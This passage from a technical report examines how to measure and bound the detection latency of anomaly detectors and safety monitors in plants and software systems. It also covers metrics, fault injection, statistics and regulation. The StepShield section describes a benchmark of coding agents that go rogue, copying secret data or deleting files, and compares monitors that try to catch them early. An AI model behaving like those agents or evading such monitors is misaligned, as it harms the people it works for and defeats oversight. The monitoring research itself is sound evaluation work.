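| Recall | 1% | almost 100% |
| Precision | 12% | 93% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

This detector would produce about 880 false alarms in just over 24 hours of normal operation. Precision rises because the adjustment turns 120 chance detections into 12,000 correct readings, while the number of false alarms stays the same.

Siwon Kim and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that random anomaly scores could match or beat published detectors on real benchmarks after point adjustment. A high adjusted F1 is therefore weak evidence that a detector works and no evidence that it detects anomalies in time.

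Kim and colleagues proposed giving full credit only if the detector flags more than a certain percentage of the fault. This makes lucky guesses less valuable but doesn't reward early alarms. With a threshold of 20%, the single alarm at step ten would no longer earn full credit, but neither would a single alarm at step one, and a detector that flagged steps six to ten would still have a recall of 100%.

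Long faults distort the score in another way. One attack accounts for 63% of all the attack readings in SWaT. With point adjustment, a detector that caught only this attack, even if only in its last second, would have a recall of 63% despite missing the other 35 attacks.

### Scores that reward early alarms

The simplest way to include time is to set a maximum delay k. The whole fault counts as detected if the detector raises an alarm within k steps of onset, and as missed otherwise. Researchers then calculate F1 as usual. *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018), by Nesime Tatbul and colleagues, includes another approach, which is to give the early part of a fault more weight in the recall. For a ten-step fault, the first step might count ten times as much as the last.

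The table compares these scores for four detectors and a ten-step fault. The maximum delay is three steps, so the deadline is step four.

| Steps flagged | In time? | Ordinary recall | Point-adjusted recall | Recall with maximum delay | Early-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | yes | 10% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| 1 to 5 | yes | 50% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 6 to 10 | no | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27% |
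| 10 only | no | 10% | 100% | 0% | 2% |

Only the score with a maximum delay separates the detectors that meet the deadline from those that miss it. Early weighting ranks a late alarm that lasts five steps above an immediate alarm that lasts one. This ranking is wrong for a safeguard that triggers an automatic shutdown at the first alarm, because later alarms have no effect.

The maximum delay k is useful only if it matches the plant's deadline. If a researcher chooses k for convenience, the score measures whether the detector met an arbitrary limit. Scoring with a maximum delay also keeps point adjustment's bias towards long faults, so detecting only SWaT's longest attack by the deadline would still give a recall of 63%.

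Alexander Lavin and Subutai Ahmad of the software company Numenta proposed a gradual reward in *Evaluating Real-Time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015). Each fault has a time window centred on its labelled onset, and only the first alarm in that window earns credit. If y runs from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end, the credit is approximately

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{5y}}-1$$

An alarm at the start earns 0.99, one in the middle earns 0.85, and one at the very end earns nothing.

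The windows together cover a tenth of the recording, divided equally among the faults, so their length does not depend on the hazard. For a four-day recording with 36 faults, each window is 16 minutes. If these were the tank's fastest faults, an alarm at onset would score 0.85, and an alarm 100 seconds later, as the tank overflowed, would score 0.76. An alarm eight minutes before onset would score higher than either, although it would normally be a false alarm.

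In *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 metrics using real detectors and random guesses. The metrics differed by up to a factor of ten in how well they distinguished real detectors from random guesses, and both the Numenta score and point adjustment had very limited resistance to inflated results. Lamberts and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a newer time-aware metric. On the SWaT dataset, a detector that fired at random half the time had a higher "affiliation" F1 score than two published detectors.

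Wagner and colleagues formally defined nine properties that a good metric should have, and none of the 37 existing metrics they analysed had all nine. One property, alarm timing, requires that if two detectors flag the same number of readings and raise the same number of alarms, the one with the earlier first alarm scores higher. Another property is that a redundant alarm later in the same fault must lower the score.

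Each score in this section violates at least one of these properties. With a maximum delay of three steps, alarms at steps one and four earn equal credit, which violates the alarm timing property. A second alarm in the same window does not lower the Numenta score. In early-weighted recall, a second alarm increases the score unless the researchers add a penalty.

These violations are not equally serious for safety. A maximum delay also violates the alarm timing property, but this is sensible because alarms at steps one and four both meet the deadline. A metric could have all nine properties and still not always rank a timely detector above a late one. For example, the timing property doesn't cover the table's comparison between an alarm at step one and alarms at steps six to ten, because those detectors flag different numbers of readings.

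Wagner and colleagues also propose two new metrics, LARM and ALARM, and prove that they have all the required properties. Users can adjust how the metrics weight different aspects of performance. But the analysis assumes that the fault labels are correct, so it doesn't solve the problem of uncertain onset.

### StepShield

The effect of timing is easier to see in software agents, because researchers can create test cases with an exact onset. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,429 records of coding agents at work. In some, the agent goes "rogue" at a known step, for example by copying secret data or deleting files. The detector sees one step at a time, before the agent carries it out, and only its first alarm counts.

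The main measure is the early intervention rate, which is the share of rogue runs that trigger an alarm where the alarm comes at the rogue step or up to three steps later. If an agent goes rogue at step 8, an alarm at any step from 8 to 11 counts as early. An alarm at step 7 doesn't count, because the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet.

Felicia and colleagues tested four detectors on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. StaticGuard looks for 847 text patterns, and ConstraintGuard checks 23 categories of rules. LLMJudge uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to assess each step. HybridGuard applies the text patterns first and uses the language model when the patterns are inconclusive. The last column of the table is the early intervention rate multiplied by recall, which gives the share of all rogue runs caught early.

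| Detector | Recall | False alarms on clean runs | F1 | Early, among detected runs | Early, among all rogue runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMJudge | 95% | 6% | 0.95 | 89% | 85% |
| HybridGuard | 76% | 44% | 0.69 | 40% | 30% |
| StaticGuard | 86% | 78% | 0.65 | 23% | 20% |
| ConstraintGuard | 24% | 25% | 0.32 | 8% | 2% |

StaticGuard's recall is higher than HybridGuard's and not far below LLMJudge's. It catches 86% of the rogue runs, but only 20% in the early window. Its timing is no better than chance, since an alarm at a random step would be early 24% of the time.

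StaticGuard's problem is false alarms rather than slowness. On average, its first alarm comes five steps before the agent goes rogue, so most of its apparent successes are false alarms in runs that later turned bad. They still count as detections because recall is based only on whether the run was rogue. In a plant, the equivalent would be an alarm that happened to sound for no reason shortly before a real fault.

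In the paper's results, accuracy and F1 rank the four detectors in the same order as the early intervention rate, and only recall gives a different order. These results don't support the abstract's description of the gap between the pattern-based detectors and the language model as "completely invisible to accuracy, recall, or F1".

A comparison of three language models shows a clearer reversal, in which the models with higher recall had lower early intervention rates. Recall was 95% and the early intervention rate 89% with GPT-4.1-mini, 93% and 93% with Claude Opus 4, and 88% and 97% with o4-mini. All three caught about 85% of the rogue runs early, so the choice between them depends more on cost and false alarms.

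Like the average in *Progress Probes*, the early intervention rate leaves out missed cases. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also reporting the rate multiplied by recall, but their main comparison uses only the rate.

That comparison, 89% against 23%, comes from only 108 rogue runs. On a larger set with 639 rogue runs, the rates were 59% for LLMJudge and 26% for StaticGuard, and LLMJudge's recall was only 62%. It therefore caught about 37% of all rogue runs early, less than half of its share on the smaller set. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to the clean runs, some of which were unusually easy or hard for particular detectors. This could explain why the false-alarm rates changed, but not why timing on the rogue runs became so much worse.

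The data are also artificial. GPT-4o and Claude 3 generated the runs from 127 incident patterns, with instructions to go rogue at a chosen step, so the benchmark has the exact onset that plant recordings often lack. The incidents had real precedents, but the runs are less realistic because they are only 3 to 20 steps long and tidier than real logs.

StepShield measures timing in steps rather than seconds, which is reasonable for an agent that waits for the monitor's approval before each action. A physical process keeps running during the check. If the monitor needed a minute for each step, its early intervention rate would stay the same, but a tank could overflow during the second check. StepShield is good evidence that a monitor with high recall can still detect problems too late, but its rates can't be converted into latency for a physical system.

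### The case for leaving delay out

Researchers who don't report delay have some good arguments. As Lamberts and colleagues note, delay alone doesn't show how many attacks a detector catches. A detector that alarms constantly has no delay, and one that catches only the most obvious attack may have very little. Classification scores show whether a detector can distinguish faulty data from normal data, which is useful to know before adapting the detector to a plant.

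For some datasets, reporting detection latency adds little information. The gas-pipeline recordings that Perez and colleagues used contain 214,580 network packets, about 60,000 of them malicious. Each malicious packet is labelled separately, and the detector either recognises it or doesn't. Latency matters more in recordings like SWaT, where an attack can last for hours.

The acceptable delay also depends on the plant. An average delay of 30 seconds would be good for the tank but useless for the steering fault. A researcher with a public dataset may not know the deadline. Lamberts and colleagues suggest that dataset creators work with industrial partners to document the acceptable delay.

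These are reasons not to report delay alone, but they don't justify leaving it out. Recall has the same weaknesses, since a constant alarm has perfect recall and recall at one plant may not carry over to another. Researchers deal with this by also reporting precision. They could likewise report delay with the share of missed faults and the false-alarm rate.

They could also publish the alarm times. Lamberts and colleagues recommend releasing a detector's exact outputs so that others can calculate new metrics later. With the alarm times and the fault onsets, the tank's operators could count how many alarms came within 60 seconds, and an engineer with a shorter deadline could use the same data. Such openness is still rare, at least for software, as only 21 of the 609 papers had an obvious link to their code.

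## How a latency bound is measured and validated

Published alarm times can help engineers choose a detector, but they come from other plants with other deadlines. To claim a bound for their own plant, engineers have to measure the detector there, and natural faults are usually too rare for that. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, recorded 9,834 episodes but only 30 fault incidents. Nineteen began with a computer or network fault, nine with a hardware fault and two with a robot that wasn't ready.

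Engineers therefore use fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. Because they choose when each fault starts, they also know its onset exactly.

### A fault-injection test

Before the test, the engineers write down the fault class and define its onset. For the tank, the class might be a level sensor that sticks or drifts low, so that the level rises by 1.25 to 2 mm a second, starting from 0.80 m or lower. Onset is the moment the unwanted rise begins. If they waited until after the test to write this down, they could leave out the faults that the detector missed.

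The class should also specify whether several faults can occur together. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) examines methods for detecting blocked rain gauges, which report no rain. Existing methods, which compare each gauge with its neighbours, worked well when the blocked gauges were scattered but performed poorly when a large group of neighbouring gauges was blocked. One method uses the median of the neighbours' readings, which is zero if more than half of them are blocked, so the day looks dry. The tank has a similar weakness if the same dirt can clog both flow meters.

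Next, the engineers set the alarm threshold on fault-free data that they use neither to train nor to test the detector. A threshold set on the training data can cause many more false alarms than intended. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) calculated anomaly scores from the outputs of five detectors and chose thresholds that only 1% of normal training readings exceeded. In the test period of the SWaT water-plant recordings, 78 to 80% of normal readings exceeded the threshold for four of the detectors.

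A detector that fires very often also appears very fast, so the engineers need to measure the false-alarm rate on further fault-free data before they trust the alarm times. To show with 95% confidence that the tank's detector averages at most one false alarm in 30 days, they need about 90 days of fault-free operation without a false alarm. If they later change the threshold, they have to repeat the latency test with new trials.

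Engineers can inject faults into recordings, a simulation or the real equipment. Mittag and colleagues added some faults, such as sensor noise, to the recorded data after the simulated flight, which gave them an identical fault-free flight for comparison. They injected actuator faults and changes in the craft's dynamics during the flight, because the controller's response affects what happens next.

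The same is often true of sensor faults. The reactor's stuck thermometer is dangerous because the network responds to it by supplying too little coolant. If engineers altered the thermometer's reading in an old recording, the recorded coolant flow would still be correct and there would be no hazard to detect. It is therefore safer to inject sensor faults into a control system while the controller is running.

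The faults should vary in size. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test in which driving software runs on real hardware connected to a simulation. The test delays sensor data, shifts the sensors' assumed positions and flips bits in the processors. If a delay exceeds what the perception model can tolerate, the test treats the frame as lost, so results for short delays may not apply to long ones.

Injected faults should also occur in different operating states. In a simulated car, *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) delayed the signal from the accelerator-pedal sensor. The car tolerated the fault during the first 120 seconds, but between 175 and 375 seconds its engine speed deviated enough to violate the safety requirements, so a two-minute test would have missed the problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) places faults where recovery is difficult,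 such as near the boundaries of restricted zones. The equivalent for the tank is a fault that begins when the tank is at its highest permitted level.

Latency also depends on when in the sampling cycle the fault starts. The lane-departure camera takes about 96 ms to raise an alarm if the fault starts just before a frame, and up to 129 ms if it starts just after one. If the test equipment always started the fault just before a frame, every trial would take about 96 ms. Engineers should start faults at random moments and add some trials just after a frame to measure the longest delay.

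The latency test should run on the computer that the plant will use, alongside all the other software that will share it. *EAST* (2026), which injects faults into simulated robots, notes that controller timing on physical hardware can differ from timing in the simulation. If the processor slows down when hot, it should be hot during the test.

The simplest way to time the alarm is to have one instrument record both the start of the fault and the alarm signal. If two computers record them, their clocks need regular synchronisation. Clocks whose rates differ by 50 parts per million drift apart by 180 ms in an hour, which is more than the camera's detection latency. With a remaining clock error of up to 2 ms, an alarm should count as timely only if its measured latency is at least 2 ms below the deadline.

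An alarm before onset is a false alarm, even if a real fault follows. Engineers should still report the trial, although it provides no detection latency. They should also be careful about discarding trials for technical reasons. If the detector's software crashes in three trials out of 100, those three trials count as missed faults. To avoid bias from discarded trials, *Alpha* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, accounts for all 169 attempts from its preliminary tests.

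### Missed faults and unfinished runs

Every trial should continue until the deadline has passed, and an alarm after the deadline counts as a miss. In practice, some runs end early because a recording is short or the equipment fails. Suppose engineers inject the tank's fastest fault ten times, with these results:

| Seconds since onset | Event | Faults still under observation before the event | Estimated share still undetected |
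|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | alarm | 10 | 90% |
| 25 | alarm | 9 | 80% |
| 30 | alarm | 8 | 70% |
| 35 | run ends | 7 | 70% |
| 40 | alarm | 6 | 58% |
| 50 | alarm | 5 | 47% |
| 55 | run ends | 4 | 47% |
| 70 | alarm | 3 | 31% |
| 90 | alarm | 2 | 16% |
| 100 | run ends | 1 | 16% |

The seven alarms took 46 seconds on average, which is within the 60-second deadline, but this average excludes the three faults that triggered no alarm.

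The last column includes the unfinished runs. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method for incomplete observations that is common in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. At each alarm, the share still undetected falls in proportion to the number of faults under observation:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

n_j is the number of faults under observation just before time t_j, and d_j is the number of alarms at that time. For example, six faults remain under observation just before the alarm at 40 seconds, so the share of faults still undetected falls by a sixth, from 70% to 58%. At the deadline it is 47%, so the detector would be late for nearly half of such faults.

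Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, use this method to estimate average detection delay as the area under the curve. For the ten tank trials, the estimate is 58 seconds, 12 more than the average for the seven alarms. The estimate is still too low, because the data end at 100 seconds with one fault undetected. Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that runs of limited length bias both averages downwards, but that the bias is smaller for the Kaplan–Meier average.

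The method assumes that the time at which a run ends is unrelated to how long the alarm would have taken. This holds if recordings have random lengths, but not if a driving test stops whenever the car leaves the road. The runs with the slowest alarms would then tend to end first, and the curve would make the detector look faster than it is. Miyagawa and Ebihara report that the bias rises sharply when runs end just before detection would have occurred.

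Engineers can avoid the assumption by counting the unfinished trials first as on time and then as late. In three of the ten tank trials, no alarm had sounded by 60 seconds, and two other trials ended before then without an alarm. Between 30% and 50% of the alarms were therefore late. For a safety claim, the engineers should use 50% or repeat the two unfinished trials.

Mittag et al. and Tematelewo instead count a missed fault's delay as the time until the recording ends, so the average delay depends on the recording's length. For example, a detector that catches nine of ten faults, each in 30 seconds, has an average delay of 37 seconds in 100-second recordings but 127 seconds in 1,000-second recordings. Tematelewo also compares the methods at thresholds where each misses 5% of the faults, so that no method looks faster because it misses more.

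### How many trials a bound needs

Suppose the detector misses the deadline with probability p. The chance that it meets the deadline in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n alarms are in time, the engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. The upper limit on the miss probability is therefore

$$p_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After 36 successful trials, the limit is still about 8%. Lower limits need many more trials:

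| Miss probability to show | Trials if no alarm is late | Trials if one alarm is late |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The engineers have to fix the number of trials in advance. If they kept adding trials until the result looked good enough, the confidence level would no longer be 95%.

For the tank, a trial with a few minutes of normal operation before the fault might take ten minutes. Running 2,995 trials back to back would then take three weeks, or five hours in a simulator that runs 100 times faster than the plant. A sensible compromise is to run most trials in simulation and repeat some on the plant to check that the alarm times agree.

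Even if a detector caught all 36 attacks in SWaT in time, that result would not establish the 8% limit. The formula applies only to trials drawn at random from the fault class, and the SWaT attacks were chosen individually. Many researchers have also developed detectors with these attacks in mind, so a detector that catches them may not catch new ones.

Trials must also be independent. If engineers inject 100 faults into each of 30 recordings, the faults in each recording share noise and operating conditions, and in the worst case all 100 have the same outcome. The 3,000 trials then provide no more evidence than 30, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. For a similar reason, *EAST* groups related trials into blocks and calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the blocks.

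The same formula applies to runtime measurements. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) timed a monitor on a physical robot arm that performs ten actions a second. The monitor took 27 ms on average, 95% of its computations took at most 27.57 ms, and all 500 measured steps met the 100 ms limit. Even if the steps were independent, up to 0.6% of future steps could be late, which is about 215 an hour. The measurements show that the monitor is usually fast enough, but they exclude the time it needs to gather evidence of a fault.

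A complete guarantee must hold for every fault in a class, but random trials measure only the average over the class. For the tank's finite moving average detector, the calculated bound on late alarms was 0.25% for the fastest fault and 2.8% at 1.25 mm/s. If the test faults were spread evenly over this range of speeds, the average bound would be 0.9%, less than a third of the worst. Engineers should therefore test the hardest faults separately. To show with 95% joint confidence that the rate of late alarms is at most 0.1% for each of ten kinds of fault, they would need 5,296 trials of each kind, all with alarms on time.

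Mittag and colleagues' tests on the simulated lander show why a test campaign should report the distribution of delays. For one anomaly, the time-series detector took an average of 27 steps over 20 flights. With a deadline of 60 steps, that average is consistent with anywhere from zero to eight late alarms. Even if none were late, 20 flights could only show that the probability of missing the deadline is at most 14%. Liu and colleagues' image-classifier test is more useful in this respect because it gives a point on the distribution, with 82% of changes detected within 100 images.

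### The limits of testing

Some safety targets are too strict to confirm by testing. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. Supporting a rate of one in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the same argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

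A safeguard's own target can be much easier to test, because the safeguard has to work only when a fault occurs. If overfilling faults occur once in 10,000 hours and the acceptable rate of unprotected faults is one in ten million hours, the detector can miss at most one fault in 1,000. Testing that target takes about 3,000 trials. The calculation depends on the fault rate, which the trials don't measure.

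Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even one in 1,000 is demanding. The trials must be a random sample of real operating conditions, each result must be judged correctly, and the system must not change over time. The conformal martingale without a reset would violate the last condition, because it detects faults more slowly the longer the plant has run normally. Some trials should therefore begin after a long fault-free period.

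They also call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical". This seems too pessimistic for the tank's test. One late alarm raises the number of trials needed for a 0.1% limit by less than 60%, as long as the engineers leave the detector unchanged. If they modify it to fix the problem, they have to start the trials again.

Confidence from other sources reduces the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without a failure support a prediction of another 10n failure-free hours. In that case, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure would be enough to cover 100,000 hours of operation in the first year. Experience from that year can support a prediction for the next.

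However, this initial confidence must come from a thorough understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks. The tank's float switch could be understood well enough to justify such confidence, unlike an autoencoder. They recommend relying as little as possible on learned components and guarding them with simpler systems. This advice is harder to follow for the lane-departure camera, because the safeguard itself needs a neural network to interpret the road.

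### Searching for the worst fault

Random trials may never include a rare combination of fault size, operating state and timing that delays the alarm, so falsification searches for one deliberately. A program simulates a fault, measures how close the alarm came to the deadline, and adjusts the fault to make the next alarm later. If there is no alarm, the program can use the detector's highest score before the deadline to estimate which changes make the fault harder to detect.

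For the tank, the program could vary the starting level, how fast the level rises and when the fault starts. It would soon move towards slower faults, where the detector is weakest. When it finds a late alarm, the engineers should repeat that case with new random noise, because a single late alarm may be due to chance. Falsification can disprove a latency bound, but finding no late alarm doesn't prove the bound, because the program may not have tried the worst fault.

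Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a stated property holds, such as "the alarm comes before the plant is unsafe". It runs a formal model of the plant many times with random disturbances and counts how often the property holds. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a model of an engine with a conventional controller. The controller turns on the cooling when the measured temperature exceeds 10 degrees. Five time steps later, a detector checks whether the engine has cooled and raises an alarm if it hasn't.

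In one simulated attack, the attacker blocks the command that turns on the cooling. The researchers tried attack times from step 9 to step 300 and estimated these probabilities once they had stabilised:

| Event | Time after the attack (steps) | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| The controller tries to turn on the cooling | 0 | 9.6% |
| The engine becomes unsafe | 4 | 9.5% |
| The detector raises an alarm | 5 | 9.4% |

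The detector caught practically every attack that blocked a command, but always one step after the engine became unsafe. Lanotte and colleagues count the delay from that moment, so they report a delay of only one step and describe the detector as quite effective. Counted from the attack, the latency is five steps and the tolerance time is four, so for safety every detection counts as a miss. An alarm two steps earlier would still have left only one step to cool the engine.

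A second attack freezes the temperature reading at a normal value. The engine can become unsafe five steps later, but the detector never raises an alarm because the controller never turns on the cooling, which would trigger the check.

Each estimate is accurate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, which can take up to

$$\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 26{,}492 \text{ runs}$$

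Checking each property of the engine without an attack took about 15 minutes on a laptop, which is fast enough to compare many designs. However, an error of one percentage point is too large to confirm a miss probability of 0.1%. The results also depend on the model, including its assumptions about noise.

For a simple monitor, engineers can prove a latency bound instead of estimating it from samples. The bound for the robot-software monitor, for example, covers every possible moment of onset, including those not tested. Such a proof holds only if its assumptions about the equipment are correct.

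### Combining the evidence

An assurance case combines these results into what Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a structured argument, in which evidence supports specific claims, which in turn support a main claim. For the tank, the main claim could be that the alarm comes before the detection deadline with a stated probability. Each kind of evidence supports part of that claim but leaves an assumption for engineers to justify in another way.

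| Evidence | What it can show for the tank | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-injection trials | How often the alarm is late for the tested faults | The tested faults represent real ones |
| Falsification | A fault with an especially late alarm, if the search finds one | The search found the worst fault |
| Statistical model checking | How often alarms are late across many operating states | The plant and noise models are accurate |
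| Formal proof | The float switch acts in time for every rise up to 1.25 mm/s | The switch works, and the valve closes within 30 seconds |
| Timing analysis | The detector finishes each computation before the next reading | The processor model is accurate |

Engineers can bound the probability of a late alarm by adding the probabilities of the separate failures. Suppose the detector gathers its evidence too slowly for at most 1% of faults, its computer is late for 0.01%, and a broken cable leaves it inactive 0.1% of the time. The alarm then misses the deadline for at most 1.11% of faults, whether or not these problems are independent. Most of that total comes from slow evidence gathering, so a better flow meter could reduce it, but a faster computer would make almost no difference.

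Results from the different methods should be checked against each other where possible. If fault injection produces an alarm after 140 ms on a system with a calculated limit of 129 ms, some assumption in the calculation is wrong, even if 140 ms still meets the deadline.

### Checks in service

Equipment ages and operating conditions change, so engineers need to keep checking the bound after installation. A log should contain the sensor readings, the detector's score, the alarm and the valve's movements, with synchronised timestamps. After a real fault, engineers can use the log to estimate when the fault began and measure the detection latency. They can also look for near misses, such as alarms that came just before the deadline.

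Because real faults are rare, the plant can also test the detector regularly with simulated faults. Once a week, for example, the system could add a false offset to the detector's copy of the level reading and measure the time to the alarm. The controller would keep using the true reading. The float switch should remain active, since a real fault might occur during the test.

Weekly tests provide only 52 trials a year. Even if every alarm is in time, that is enough to show only that the miss probability is at most 5.6%, with 95% confidence. The main benefit of weekly tests is revealing a broken safeguard. If the detector fails unnoticed once a year on average, weekly tests leave it broken for an average of about three and a half days each time, or 1% of the year. Daily tests would reduce this to 0.14%. Engineers should include this time in the probability of a missed deadline.

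An update to the controller can invalidate the bound even if the detector stays the same. Suppose the updated controller opens and closes the tank's inlet more abruptly. The flow meters and the level sensor may then disagree briefly during normal operation, causing false alarms. If the operators raise the threshold to prevent these false alarms, the detector will take longer to raise real ones.

After an update, engineers should measure the false-alarm rate again and repeat the fault-injection trials, starting with the worst faults they have found. Old recordings are enough to check a new detector for false alarms, but they are not enough when the controller is new, because it would have operated the plant differently. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* recommends validating new models locally before they can affect enforcement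 and keeping the option to return to the old version.

Updating a detector's reference data for normal operation can also worsen detection. Shi and colleagues used a simple check to decide whether the old reference data still described a plant, and they recommend repeating it after every model change. They tried the update on all 15 combinations of detector and dataset. It improved the separation of attacks from normal data in four of the seven cases where the check indicated that an update was needed, and worsened it in all of the other eight. A long attack can also become part of the new reference data, which makes the attack harder to detect.

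If a full test takes three weeks and the network changes every week, each version will be replaced before its test finishes. The engineers could update less often or base the safety claim on parts that the updates don't affect. The float switch's proof remains valid whatever the network does, as long as the inlet pipe, the switch and the valve stay the same.

### What a paper or supplier should report

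A report on detection latency should include:

- the fault class, with sizes, speeds and combinations, and the moment that counts as onset
- the detection deadline and its derivation from the hazard
- the operating states in the test and the method of choosing when each fault starts
- the alarm threshold and the data behind it
- the false-alarm rate per hour, with the length of the fault-free test
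- the hardware, its other workload and the clock error
- the number of trials, any dependence between them, and every excluded trial with the reason
- the share of late or missing alarms for each kind of fault, with a 95% upper limit
- the alarm time for every trial, with unfinished runs marked as such
- the worst fault found and the extent of the search
- the software versions and the changes that would require a new test

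## What standards and regulators ask for

Few AI rules require suppliers to measure detection latency. The EU's AI Act and the main international guidance for industrial plants both call for monitoring, but neither specifies how soon an alarm must come. When an AI component does face a time limit, it usually comes from older safety standards for ordinary machinery.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has its most detailed safety requirements for "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 describes safety components as parts that the infrastructure does not need to function. It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. On that reading, a learned detector in a waterworks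 would be high-risk, but the learned controller it monitors might not be, and a detector that looks only for cyberattacks would be exempt.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes noticing anomalies and stopping the system in a safe state. Neither article sets a time limit. Effective oversight has to begin before the harm occurs, for example before a tank overflows, but the provider has to work out how quickly people must be able to detect a fault and respond.

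Article 9 comes closest to requiring the complete guarantee of detection time. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For the tank, the metric could be the share of alarms raised within 60 seconds of onset, and the threshold could be 99.9%. But a provider could also choose recall, which doesn't depend on when the alarm comes.

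The Act does set time limits for reporting serious incidents. Providers generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. These limits help regulators learn from accidents but don't affect whether an alarm comes in time to prevent one.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Cars, trains and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to them directly.

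### Guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) is the computer systems that control physical equipment. The guidance warns that AI systems "may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT environments". It adds that these requirements vary significantly by sector and matter more when the AI takes an active part in control.

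The guidance is voluntary. It recommends testing AI systems for latency and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, but it gives no figures for either and no method for deriving them.

The timing warning is mainly about how quickly an AI system responds, not how quickly anyone notices that it has failed. A controller could send every command within ten milliseconds and still send the wrong commands for an hour. The agencies also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They recommend limiting AI's active control unless a human is in the loop. That works if the AI occasionally proposes a change that an operator can check first, but no operator could approve a new inlet setting for the tank every second.

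The guidance does include a lead time in one fictional assessment, where an operator wants AI to detect potential failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The assessment gives no values for β or α, since it doesn't specify what share of failures the system must catch by then and requires only that false alarms be "rare".

CISA and its partners are more definite about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their concern is reliability, so a faster model would not address it.

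### Functional-safety standards for AI

The main international reference on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged as an Indian standard.

One design in TR 5469 resembles Simplex, with a monitor that switches from the AI to a backup. For developers of such monitors, it lists four points to consider:

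- the types of AI fault that the monitor detects
- the ways in which those faults show up during operation
- the performance of different monitors
- the intervention that follows detection

The list does not mention detection time, though it could count as part of performance. The surrounding text does require that, in a system with dynamics, the monitor decide early enough for the plant to reach a safe state despite its inertia. This is SOTER's switching rule in words, and engineers can turn it into a deadline if they know how fast the plant and its backup respond.

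An annex considers which of the software techniques in IEC 61508 suit AI. It carries over two timing techniques: cyclic operation with a "guaranteed maximum cycle time" and event-driven operation with a "guaranteed maximum response time". Both limit only runtime, not the time a detector needs to gather evidence.

The annex is also limited to Class I technology in TR 5469, for which existing safety standards are sufficient. Class II requires additional methods, and for Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One AI system can contain parts from different classes. The C++ library that runs a neural network can be in Class I, but a deep-learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III. The timing techniques therefore apply most clearly to the code that runs the network. Limiting how long the network's own errors go undetected is harder.

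A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. The reason given in the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, is that existing general safety standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems. According to the project page *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body, engineers are to use Part 1 with the applicable functional-safety standards. Existing time limits would therefore continue to apply. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that Part 3, which contains examples, was at the committee-draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

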